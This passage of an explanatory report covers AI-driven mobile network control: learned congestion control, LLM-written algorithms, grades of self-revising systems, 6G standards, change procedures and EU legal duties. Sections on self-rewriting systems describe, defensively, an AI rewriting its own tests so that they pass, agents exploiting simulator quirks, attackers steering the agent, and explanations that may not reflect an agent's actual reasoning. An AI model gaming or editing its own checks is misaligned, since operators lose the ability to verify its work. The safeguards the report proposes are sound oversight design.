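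Remy then built a table of rules, each for a range of conditions. The sender recognised these conditions from the recent spacing of the packets it had sent, the recent spacing of the acknowledgements it received, and how much longer the latest round trip took than the shortest one so far. The matching rule specified how much unacknowledged data the sender could have in transit and how long to wait between packets.

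The program started with a single rule for all conditions. It simulated networks from the given range, found the most-used rule, tried about 100 changes to its action and kept the best. It repeated this until no change improved the results. Every few rounds, it split the most-used rule into eight narrower ones. The program ran for a few hours on large servers, and each finished table had between 162 and 204 rules. The senders then followed the table without further learning.

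The table below compares the *δ* = 0.1 version with four human-designed methods in simulation. Cubic, Compound and Vegas run only on the sending computer, while XCP also requires support from routers.

| Remy compared with | Fixed link, 8 senders: data rate | Same: queueing delay | Verizon 4G recording, 4 senders: data rate | Same: queueing delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 1.7 times as high | 3.4 times shorter | 1.2 times as high | 1.7 times shorter |
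| Compound | 2.1 times as high | 2.7 times shorter | 1.3 times as high | 1.3 times shorter |
| Vegas | 3.1 times as high | 1.2 times shorter | 2.2 times as high | 2.3 times longer |
| XCP | 1.4 times as high | 4.3 times shorter | 1.7 times as high | 1.3 times longer |

The fixed link was within the range given to Remy. Most of Remy's advantages shrank on the 4G recording, which was outside that range, with speeds between 0 and 50 megabits a second.

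Winstein and Balakrishnan could read every rule, but wrote that "we do not yet understand clearly why they work". They tried to write better rules by hand and failed. They still considered the approach worthwhile because, if two of Remy's tables differ, people can trace the difference to the assumptions, the objective or the quality of the search. With hand-written congestion control, it is often hard to say why one variant is better, since nobody wrote down what the original rules were meant to maximise. This is a good argument for stating assumptions explicitly, but the result then depends on whether those assumptions are true.

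### When the assumptions are wrong

In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control* (2014), Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues used Remy to measure which wrong assumptions about a network matter. They designed rules for one kind of network and ran them in simulations of another.

| Assumption tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Link speed | Rules designed for a thousandfold range of speeds came within 3% of the data rate of rules designed for a twofold range, with 46% more queueing delay |
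| Layout of the network | Rules designed for one bottleneck lost 17% of the data rate on a path with two |
| Round-trip time | Rules designed for exactly 150 milliseconds did well from 50 to 250, but very badly below 50 |
| Number of senders | Rules designed for one or two senders caused long queues or repeated losses with 100 |
| Other senders' rules | Rules designed without older TCP traffic in mind failed to get a fair share of the link when competing with it |

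Simplifying the layout did surprisingly little harm, and the rules still achieved 7.2 times the average data rate of Cubic. The number of senders mattered far more. Rules designed for one or two senders use up spare capacity quickly, so a hundred senders following them at once overload the link. Designing for up to 100 senders fixed this but made the rules too cautious when there were only a few.

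Designing rules to share a link with older TCP traffic also had a drawback. When that traffic was present, these rules got 36% more throughput and had 37% less queueing delay than rules designed without it. But the rules designed without it had 55% less queueing delay when the traffic was absent, so people have to decide which situation to design for.

The easiest improvement was to vary the design conditions slightly. Rules designed for round-trip times of 145 to 155 milliseconds, instead of exactly 150, worked well from 1 to 300 milliseconds.

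These were simple simulations of congestion control, so the percentages don't carry over to switching cells. Some wrong assumptions will probably still do more harm than others, since an engineer could easily have guessed that the layout mattered more than the number of senders. In the running example, the retraining program might perform well with 20% more traffic but badly with a second application that moves users between the same cells. The operator can test this by breaking one assumption at a time in simulation. It should then monitor the assumptions that matter and return to the fallback when one no longer holds.

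### Algorithms written by language models

A language model can change the program itself, whereas Remy could only fill in a table whose form people had fixed. In *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025), He, Gottipati and colleagues asked four language models to improve the implementation of BBR, a widely used congestion-control method, in the production software MsQuic. The models received the full source code, more than 1,000 lines, and returned replacements only for the parts they changed.

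He and colleagues tested the candidates in an emulator, using recordings from broadband, satellite, 4G and 5G connections. They scored each candidate against the original BBR:

*u* = relative gain in data rate − 10 × relative increase in delay

With this weighting, 1% more delay cancels out a 10% gain in data rate. The largest improvement was a 27% gain in data rate with a negligible effect on delay.

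Writing a candidate took less than a minute, but testing it under all 408 network conditions took about seven hours. At that rate, testing 500 candidates one after another would take 142 days. He and colleagues developed a method that estimates a candidate's average score from a well-chosen subset of conditions, which cut the testing time per candidate by up to 87.6%, to as little as about 50 minutes.

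Such shortcuts are better suited to finding good candidates than to deciding whether to release one. The method estimates only an average. A candidate that raised the data rate by 30% in 400 conditions and cut it by 80% in the other eight would still show an average gain of about 28%, and those eight might all be satellite links. Picking the best of many candidates also favours lucky ones, so the operator should retest the winner on conditions not used to choose it.

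Language models have also written algorithms for the radio link. Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Telco Engineer*, had agents write, test and refine methods for link adaptation and for channel estimation (working out how a signal has been distorted on its way to the receiver). Within hours, the agents produced algorithms that matched and sometimes outperformed conventional ones. This research is new, and *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026), which reports initial experiments with a similar search, names only two directly related publications.

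Aït Aoudia and colleagues call the generated algorithms "fully explainable", unlike neural networks. An engineer can follow such code line by line, which makes mistakes much easier to find and correct. But Remy's rules were readable too, and experts still couldn't explain why they worked together. An engineer can also understand every line of a program without knowing how it will behave on a network outside its tests.

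An agent can also write the mathematical problem and leave a conventional optimiser to solve it. *Agentic Wireless Optimization* (2026) warns that the reliability of this approach depends on how accurately the generated model describes the real problem. If the agent leaves out the capacity limits of neighbouring cells, the optimiser may return a solution that is optimal for the model but overloads those cells in practice.

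In all these cases, the language model does its work before the algorithm runs. Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026), in *CCA Reimagined*, instead had a language model make congestion-control decisions during operation. In emulation, this cut delay by up to 50% compared with traditional methods, with a data-rate loss that could be below 0.3%. With this approach, the operator has to run a large model for as long as the network uses it, and engineers have no finished program to review. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) describes learned congestion control in general as still in its early days.

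Tan prefers generated code for similar reasons. It adds no computing overhead to each decision, engineers can test it before release, and an agent can rewrite it when traffic changes. According to Tan, this removes the main burdens that kept learned models from spreading through computer systems. The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that some of the burden moves to testing instead, since each minute of writing code led to hours of emulation. They also consider it infeasible to deploy generated algorithms directly on real networks because the code may be inefficient or wrong.

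### Tan's three grades of self-revision

Tan distinguishes three grades of system by what an AI may revise without a person. Each grade also needs evidence that someone can audit.

| Grade | What the AI may change | In the running example | Evidence Tan requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning | Settings of the existing program | Retrain the model or move its threshold | A log of what changed in the traffic, the old and new settings, and the outcome |
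| Self-rewriting | The program, but not its inputs, outputs, objective or inviolable limits | Replace the threshold rule with a decision tree | The changed code, the tests it passed, the reason for the change and the fallback that remains |
| Self-architecting | The design itself | Add a new measurement, or control antennas as well as cells | The new design and new tests, with an argument that these still protect the limits |

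The first two versions of the cell-switching rule have no grade because people make every change. The policy retrained nightly is self-tuning. The agent that rewrites code is self-rewriting. This form is weak if an engineer has to ask for each new version and strong if the system detects the need itself.

A self-tuning system can reach a point where no setting works well. Suppose the application switches cells off when their current load is below a threshold. New warehouses open near ten of the sixty cells, with a shift that starts at 02:00. At 01:45, all sixty cells have a load of 5%, but by 02:00 the ten near the warehouses are busy. A threshold above 5% switches off all sixty and leaves the warehouse staff with poor service, while a threshold below 5% keeps all sixty on and saves no energy. A rule that also used the load at the same time on previous nights could keep those ten on and switch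 off the other fifty.

The tuning program would choose the lower threshold and correctly report that it was the best one that met the service limit. No alarm would sound. Tan calls this failure saturation and describes it as silent, because a self-tuning system cannot check whether a threshold is the right kind of rule. An engineer might notice the lost savings but could easily blame growing traffic.

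Tan therefore requires a self-rewriting system to have an escalation detector, which detects when tuning has stopped helping and triggers a new version of the program. Tan considers this detector the most valuable part of such a system, and harder to build than the skill it monitors, but gives no design for one. In the running example, an operator could calculate each week what an ideal strategy would have saved, as Reiss and colleagues did for their test week. If the application's savings fall from 85% to 40% of that ideal and stay there after retuning, the rule itself probably needs replacing. This check would have revealed the warehouse problem, because the ideal strategy would still have put fifty cells to sleep.

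The detector can only trigger changes that the system has the authority to make. If the new rule needs a measurement that the application doesn't receive, such as the signal strength inside the warehouses, adding that measurement is a design decision that a self-rewriting system would have to pass to people.

Every new version must also pass a verification procedure, which could include replayed traffic, checks of the limits and deliberately difficult cases. The verified non-AI fallback described earlier must remain available in case a new version passes the tests and still does harm, but it can take over only if some measurement shows that harm. Engineers also have to retest the fallback, because a fixed rule they verified three years ago may be unsafe for today's traffic.

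Tan also warns that standing authority to write and release code gives attackers a new target. They could generate traffic to steer the agent towards a bad program, or to set off the detector.

Tan's paper proposes a definition and reports no experiment. It argues that systems capable of the strong form of self-rewriting are close because the ability to write the code already exists, and that the remaining obstacles are safeguards such as the detector. That may be right, but the paper doesn't show how often such a detector would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

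### When the system rewrites its own tests

A self-rewriting system keeps a program's inputs and outputs the same, so old tests still fit the new code, but a self-architecting system changes them. Suppose it starts lowering the power of cells gradually instead of switching them off. A test that checks whether the forty coverage cells are on would still pass if the new program turned one down so far that its signal no longer reached the end of the street. The tests therefore have to change with the design, and Tan asks who checks the checker once they do.

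Tan answers that a person must still be able to audit the new tests and the argument that they protect the same limits. Tan accepts that this restricts the system to designs people can understand, and regards the highest grade as an aspiration, within limits negotiated with everyone who depends on the design.

The operator can reduce the problem by keeping some tests that don't depend on the design. Test phones in every street could attempt a call and a download each hour. Those tests stay valid whether the system switches cells off, lowers their power or tilts their antennas. The system must not be able to change the tests or decide which results count.

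The problem also arises, in a milder form, when the tests stay fixed. An agent that tries hundreds of programs against the same tests may find one that exploits a quirk in the simulator. Winstein and Balakrishnan guarded against this by designing rules in one simulator and evaluating them in another. The operator could also keep some difficult nights hidden from the agent and replace them once the agent has seen the results.

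### How 6G standards treat models that change

Standards bodies face a related problem, because any model they wrote into a specification would be out of date before the equipment went on sale. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 3GPP's work as of 30 June 2026. 3GPP is working on how to collect data for models, deliver them, manage their life cycle, monitor their performance and keep them under the operator's control, but the models themselves are outside the scope of the standard. Much of this work is still in draft, and 3GPP plans to complete the first 6G protocol specifications in December 2028. For now, 3GPP assumes that vendors train models offline, and fine-tuning during operation is a long-term aim.

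Lin (2026), in *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface*, explains why a standard often doesn't need to cover the model. If a phone uses a neural network only to receive signals better, the base station doesn't need information about it. The two sides have to coordinate when one side's model changes what the other side has to do.

Lin, who works for the chip company NVIDIA, gives the example of reference signals, the known patterns that a base station transmits so that phones can measure the radio channel. These patterns take up capacity that could carry data. A phone with a good learned receiver may manage with fewer of them, but the base station has to know when it is safe to leave some out. Lin proposes these steps:

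1. The phone reports which reduced patterns it supports, and under what conditions.
2. The base station configures a normal pattern and a reduced one, together with the rules for changing between them.
3. The phone reports whether the reduced pattern is usable at present.
4. The base station activates the reduced pattern and selects one of the two for each transmission.
5. The phone reports high, medium or low confidence, or that it has no estimate. A single low report, or a set number of medium ones in a row, makes the base station return to the normal pattern.
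6. The base station may use the reduced pattern again only after the phone has reported it usable and given a set number of high reports in a row.

The phone can ask to return to the normal pattern, but the base station decides. Returning to the normal pattern is easier than leaving it again, which prevents repeated switching back and forth.

The confidence reports would be worthless if each vendor defined them differently. Lin therefore ties them to a measurable event, the phone decoding a transmission at the first attempt, so that testers could check the reports without inspecting the model. Under conditions unlike those in training, the phone would have to report, within a time limit, that the reduced pattern is unusable or that its confidence is low or unavailable.

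According to Lin, 3GPP's Release 19 specifications already include ways to configure, activate and monitor AI functions for managing radio beams, predicting the channel and locating phones. A separate specification, TS 28.105, covers training, testing, deploying, monitoring, updating and withdrawing models. The common procedure above, the confidence reports and the rule for resuming are Lin's proposals and are not part of any standard.

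### What moves to vendors and operators

Mobile standards have long let vendors choose their own receivers and scheduling methods, so leaving the AI model unspecified continues an old practice. It matters more, however, when the model changes after purchase. The vendor decides what data to train it on, when to retrain it and how to show that the new version works. The operator has to decide whether to activate that version, which results to monitor and when to revert. A standard command for withdrawing a model is useful, but it doesn't help the operator decide whether the model is good enough.

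The operator may not learn that a model has changed. In Lin's proposal, the phone and base station exchange a version number that identifies only behaviour visible to the other side. A vendor could retrain the model and keep the same number if that behaviour stayed the same. The management system would hold the versions of models in the network, but the phone manages its own. To trace a fault to a particular model, an operator therefore has to require version records in its contracts with equipment vendors, and may be unable to get them for customers' phones.

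Models also have to match when a phone compresses its channel measurements with one learned model and the base station reconstructs them with another. With three base station vendors and 20 common types of phone, and four model versions in use for each type, there are 240 combinations to test. Ngo and colleagues say that leaving models out of the standard makes testing across vendors harder, and call the approach "a bet rather than a demonstrated outcome". 3GPP is running trials of joint training because standard procedures alone don't yet guarantee that two vendors' models will work together.

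The cell-switching application avoids this last problem because it runs entirely on the operator's side. The rules for testing, updating and withdrawing its models matter more than the radio procedures.

### A procedure for changes

The operator can sort revisions by whether people have already tested and approved what the new version may do. The table shows one proposed procedure for the running example, not an industry standard.

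| Revision | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A more cautious switch-off threshold | Log entry | The likely cost is wasted electricity |
| A bolder threshold, within a range that engineers have tested and approved | Log entry | People have already approved the whole range |
| Return to the previous night's version | Log entry | It has just run on the live network |
| A model retrained on newer data of the same kind | Automatic retest every day | The program is the same, but its choices may differ |
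| Return to a version from six months ago | Retest on recent traffic | Drift may have made it unsafe |
| New code, or a vendor's new model, with the same inputs, outputs and limits | Code review where the code is available, and retest from replay onwards | Earlier results apply to a different program |
| A threshold outside the approved range | New human decision | Nobody has accepted the poorer service it may cause |
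| A new data source, more cells or longer hours | New human decision | It changes the design or the permissions |
| A different objective, limit or order of priority | New human decision | It changes what the operator wants |
| A change to the tests, the detector, the fallback or the log | New human decision by someone other than the proposer | It changes how people would discover a mistake |

The second row fits the earlier rule that a person approves changes to the threshold. Engineers approve the range once, after testing both ends. The tuning program can then adjust the threshold within that range but can't widen the range.

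New human decisions usually lead to retesting as well. If the operator extends the application's hours to seven in the morning, someone first has to accept the risk to early commuters, and the application then has to pass tests with their traffic. A retest can also lead to a human decision. If the new code saves more energy but slows the network in one district, a person has to decide whether that is acceptable, whether or not the code passes its tests.

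The daily retest for the model that is retrained nightly has to finish before midnight. It could replay difficult nights that the training program never sees, including ones with a failed coverage cell. If the model fails or the test runs late, the application keeps the previous model. After a week without a successful update, the operator should investigate, since repeated failures may mean the rule needs replacing.

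Each log entry should contain the old and new versions, the reason for the change, the test results and the version to restore if the change goes wrong. The application should attach the version number to every switching decision, so that an engineer can find out later which model put cell 37 to sleep. A change that needs only a log entry here could still count as a "substantial modification" in law.

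Small revisions can add up to a large one. Suppose the daily retest accepts any model that changes at most 2% of the previous model's choices, or about 29 of the 1,440 in a night. If every model passed for a month, the last could differ from the first in up to 60% of its choices. The retest should also compare each model with the last version that a person approved. If the limit for that comparison is 10%, the training program can keep making small adjustments until 144 choices differ from the approved version. An engineer then has to decide whether the application still does what the operator intended.

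## Legal responsibility and records

An operator is responsible for its service whether an engineer, a fixed rule or an AI system makes the control decisions. In the EU, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, so the operator first has to find out whether its system falls into that category.

### When network AI is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 2 includes AI systems intended as "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure". An AI system that manages a mobile network is therefore high-risk under this point only if the network is critical digital infrastructure and the system is intended as a safety component.

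The Act relies on *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022) for the first condition. The directive covers the resilience of critical entities, and its categories include public communications networks. The Austrian telecom regulator RTR explains that a Member State must also have designated the company as a critical entity. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the same AI system falls outside point 2 if a company without that designation uses it. Operators do not have to tell vendors whether they have been designated, but they can ask for high-risk compliance in their procurement documents.

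The second condition is harder to apply. *Recital 55* of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the health and safety of people and property, or the physical integrity of the infrastructure, but are not needed for it to function. It excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the EU AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the failure criterion can cover systems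 that seem unrelated to safety.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, before the EU adopted the new definition. The Commission took comments until 23 July, so operators should check for a final version. Even a final version would not bind the courts, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in the draft.

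### Three systems under the test

The last column below is an interpretation. It assumes that the operator is a designated critical entity.

| System | Intended purpose | What its failure could do | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell switching to save energy | Use less electricity | Leave an area without coverage, if nothing else protects it | Not high-risk if a separate safeguard protects coverage; otherwise uncertain |
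| Fault repair | Restore service | Cause or prolong an outage | Not high-risk if it only diagnoses; uncertain if it changes equipment |
| Protection of emergency calls | Let people reach emergency services | Stop someone calling an ambulance | High-risk, if the system uses AI |

The energy application's purpose is optimisation, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives network optimisation and load prediction as examples outside the high-risk class. But if the application could switch off the only working cell in an area, its failure could endanger someone.

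Two of the Commission's electricity examples help the operator here. The draft excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes, because it has no direct link to the harm, although its errors could affect the supply. This comparison is imperfect because the energy application also acts on equipment. The second example, a system that optimises the grid by forecasting demand, fits better. The draft excludes it because other systems handle the core safety functions. In the running example, the checking program protects the coverage cells, and the fallback wakes capacity cells if a coverage cell fails. An operator with both safeguards has a good argument that its energy application is not high-risk.

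The safeguards need their own classification. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so a fixed list of protected cells falls outside it. A learned model that decides which cells emergency callers need could be a safety component even if the energy application is not. Splitting a system into parts does not avoid the rules, because the European Commission would assess linked agents as a whole if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

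The classification of fault repair is less clear. The European Commission's examples exclude trouble-ticket management and a tool that warns a grid control centre of likely outages, partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. An agent that restarts base stations can cause one. Two other examples are hard to reconcile. The draft includes a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical grid functions but excludes one that detects anomalies for a human to check, even though the Commission also says that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect its classification. Adding an approval step therefore may not take a repair agent out of the high-risk class.

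A learned system that keeps radio capacity free for emergency calls is the clearest case of the three because it has a safety purpose. If it also ranked callers by urgency, it could fall under point 5(d) of Annex III, which covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls.

AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. Base stations are radio equipment, but the European Union has now clarified that an assessment does not meet this condition if it is required only because of risks, such as radio interference, that pose no danger to health and safety.

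Sharma's claim that telecom AI managing critical infrastructure is "likely high-risk under Annex III" is too broad because it doesn't consider whether the system is a safety component. Sharma's example of an application that shuts down an area's only emergency cell is one of the stronger cases for high-risk status, but it doesn't show that a system for predicting traffic is also high-risk.

The Act requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't require any particular autonomy Level or combination of Levels. An industry certificate is not enough to show that a system meets this requirement. TM Forum gave Rakuten Mobile's energy-saving system a score of 4.0 for a limited set of scenarios, but Soldani and colleagues note that TM Forum validates the assessment method and supporting evidence, not how the network performs.

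### When the duties start and what they require

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the European Union, the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model if at least one unit was lawfully on the market or in service before 2 December 2027.

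Retraining the energy application on newer data of the same kind would probably leave its design unchanged. Giving it control of antennas as well as cells looks like a significant change. An operator that relies on the exemption should therefore keep a description of the design as it stood on 1 December 2027.

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. The law firm VdA reprints the 2024 text in *AI Act User Friendly Version*. Three articles matter most for daily operation.

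| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logging | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor its operation |
| 14: human oversight | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Let people understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, reject or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state |
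| 26: use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people with the authority to intervene, check input data under its control, monitor the system and keep its logs |

Article 12 does not specify the fields in a network system's log, so a system could comply and still not record what an investigator needs. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

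Article 14 does not require a person to approve every cell shutdown. But stopping the energy application has to leave the network in a safe state, so freezing it with cells still asleep would not be enough. The article also requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, though this legal duty does not solve the problems of attention and lost practice described earlier.

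### Who is the provider?

Before a high-risk system enters service, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For critical infrastructure, the provider does this without an outside assessor. In every row of the following table, the operator is the deployer, and the system is assumed to be high-risk by the end of the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Provider |
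|---|---|
| The vendor supplies a finished application, and the operator sets targets within its instructions | Vendor |
| The operator builds an application around a vendor's model and puts it into service under its own name | Operator |
| The operator retrains the vendor's application as the vendor planned and assessed | Vendor |
| The operator makes a substantial modification | Operator |
| The operator gives an ordinary energy application the task of protecting emergency calls | Operator |

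An operator does not become a provider just by setting an objective. In the last row, the operator has changed the intended purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk.

When an operator becomes the provider in this way, the European Union requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, so an operator should look for such a clause before giving the application a safety task. Any provider that builds a supplier's model or tool into a high-risk system also needs a written agreement on the information and technical access the supplier will give. This rule exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose AI models.

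Operators that take more control of their networks can also take on more legal duties. Soldani (2026), in *Operator-Controlled 6G*, complains that operators sometimes wait years for a vendor to change how their network behaves, and argues that they should own the software that controls the network. An operator that follows this advice and develops its own high-risk system will also have to assess and document that system.

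### Substantial modifications and planned changes

A change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system then needs a new assessment, even if only the same operator continues to use it.

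Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and they were assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation. For nightly retraining, the provider could specify the permitted data, the retraining program, the acceptance tests and how far a model may depart from the last approved version. The documentation should also state what happens when a model fails those tests.

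The operator's own change procedure may classify changes differently from the Act. Suppose the vendor assessed switch-off thresholds between 0.15 and 0.25, and the operator's engineers later tested and approved a range up to 0.30. Under the operator's procedure, moving the threshold to 0.30 needs only a log entry. Under the Act, it is an unplanned change, and if it makes the system less accurate than the Act requires, it is a substantial modification and the operator would become the provider.

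An agent that rewrites its own code is a harder case, because a provider can plan the tests that new programs must pass but can hardly describe programs that nobody has written yet. Fixed tests alone may therefore not be enough to make the changes "pre-determined". Until a regulator or court says otherwise, the cautious course is to have a person decide whether each rewrite needs a new assessment.

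### Duties that apply whoever decides

Telecom law applies even when the AI Act does not. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555) requires operators to manage risks to their networks, including those from suppliers, and makes their management responsible for approving the measures. An outage can count as a significant incident under the directive whether an attacker, an engineer or an AI agent caused it. The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is normally due within a month of that notification.

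Article 108 of the European Electronic Communications Code (Directive (EU) 2018/1972) requires Member States to ensure that providers of voice services take all necessary measures for uninterrupted access to emergency services. National law turns this into duties for each operator, so the exact wording and penalties vary by country.

The United Kingdom's Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021, similarly requires operators to identify, reduce and prepare for the risk of "security compromises". These include anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality, so a harmful mass shutdown of cells could count even if no attacker was involved. Ofcom, the UK regulator, also sets conditions that require operators to take all necessary measures to keep emergency services reachable.

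Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in 2024 after nearly 14,000 attempts to call the emergency services failed on one day in June 2023. The cause was a configuration error, not an AI decision. Ofcom faulted BT for inadequate warning systems and procedures. An operator whose AI system caused a similar failure could expect the same questions about its preparation.

### A record of one cell shutdown

An operator has only three days to prepare the fuller NIS2 notification, so it needs records that let it explain a decision quickly. The entry below, with illustrative values, would let an investigator reconstruct why cell 37 switched off at 02:15.

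| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and time | Decision 0318-37-10, proposed at 02:14:50, with clocks synchronised across the network |
| Framework version | Version 12: objective, service limits, list of coverage cells and permitted hours, with the name of the manager who approved them |
| Model version | Model of 17 March, trained on the previous two weeks; code version 4.2; threshold 0.20 |
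| Inputs | Ten load readings for cell 37 and each neighbouring cell, with the time and source of each; required data rate 10 megabits a second |
| Proposal | Switch off cell 37 until 02:30; estimated probability that it must stay on: 0.14 |
| Checks | Permitted cell: pass. Coverage cell working: pass. Neighbour 41 on and below its load limit: pass. Version of each rule and age of its data |
| Approval | No individual approval; standing permission 6, valid until 30 June |
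| Command | Cell empty at 02:15:20; command sent at 02:15:21; base station confirmed at 02:15:23 |
| Result | Data rates and failed call attempts nearby, test-phone results, and the time the cell came back on |

The version numbers help only if the operator also keeps the versions they refer to. An investigator should be able to load the stored model, enter the recorded readings and get 0.14 again. The operator also has to be able to recover the framework exactly as it stood that night, because the list of coverage cells may have been corrected since.

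Soldani and colleagues describe similar steps in Rakuten Mobile's energy-saving system, which collects data every 15 minutes and sends its commands automatically. The system rolls back a change if measurements show poor performance, and opens a ticket for staff after repeated failures. If the records of all these steps shared a decision number, an investigator could follow one shutdown from start to finish.

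Suppose someone near cell 37 could not call an ambulance at 02:20. The record shows that the coverage cell was working at 02:15, but the alarm log shows it failed at 02:17. The shutdown was reasonable when the checker approved it, so the investigator has to find out why the fallback did not wake cell 37. A log of switch-offs would not be enough for this. The operator also needs to record decisions to keep a cell on, attempts to wake one, and alarms that should have triggered a response.

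The records need little storage. At five kilobytes per entry, records of the application's 1,440 choices take up about 7 megabytes a night, or 1.3 gigabytes over six months. The operator should keep the entries longer if an investigation or a legal claim is open. Cell totals are usually enough, so the record does not have to identify individual customers.

The checking program should write the entry, not the energy application, and the application should not be able to alter the log. The checking program should save the proposal and the checks before it sends the command. If it can't save them, it should leave the cell on. The management system can add the result afterwards without overwriting anything.

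A language-model agent needs a fuller record, because it may give a different answer when an investigator repeats the request, and its vendor may have withdrawn the model by then. The operator should store the complete instructions, the data the agent retrieved, every tool call and its result, and the final proposal. The operator should also store the agent's explanation, but an investigator should check it against the tool results, because it may not describe what led to the proposal.
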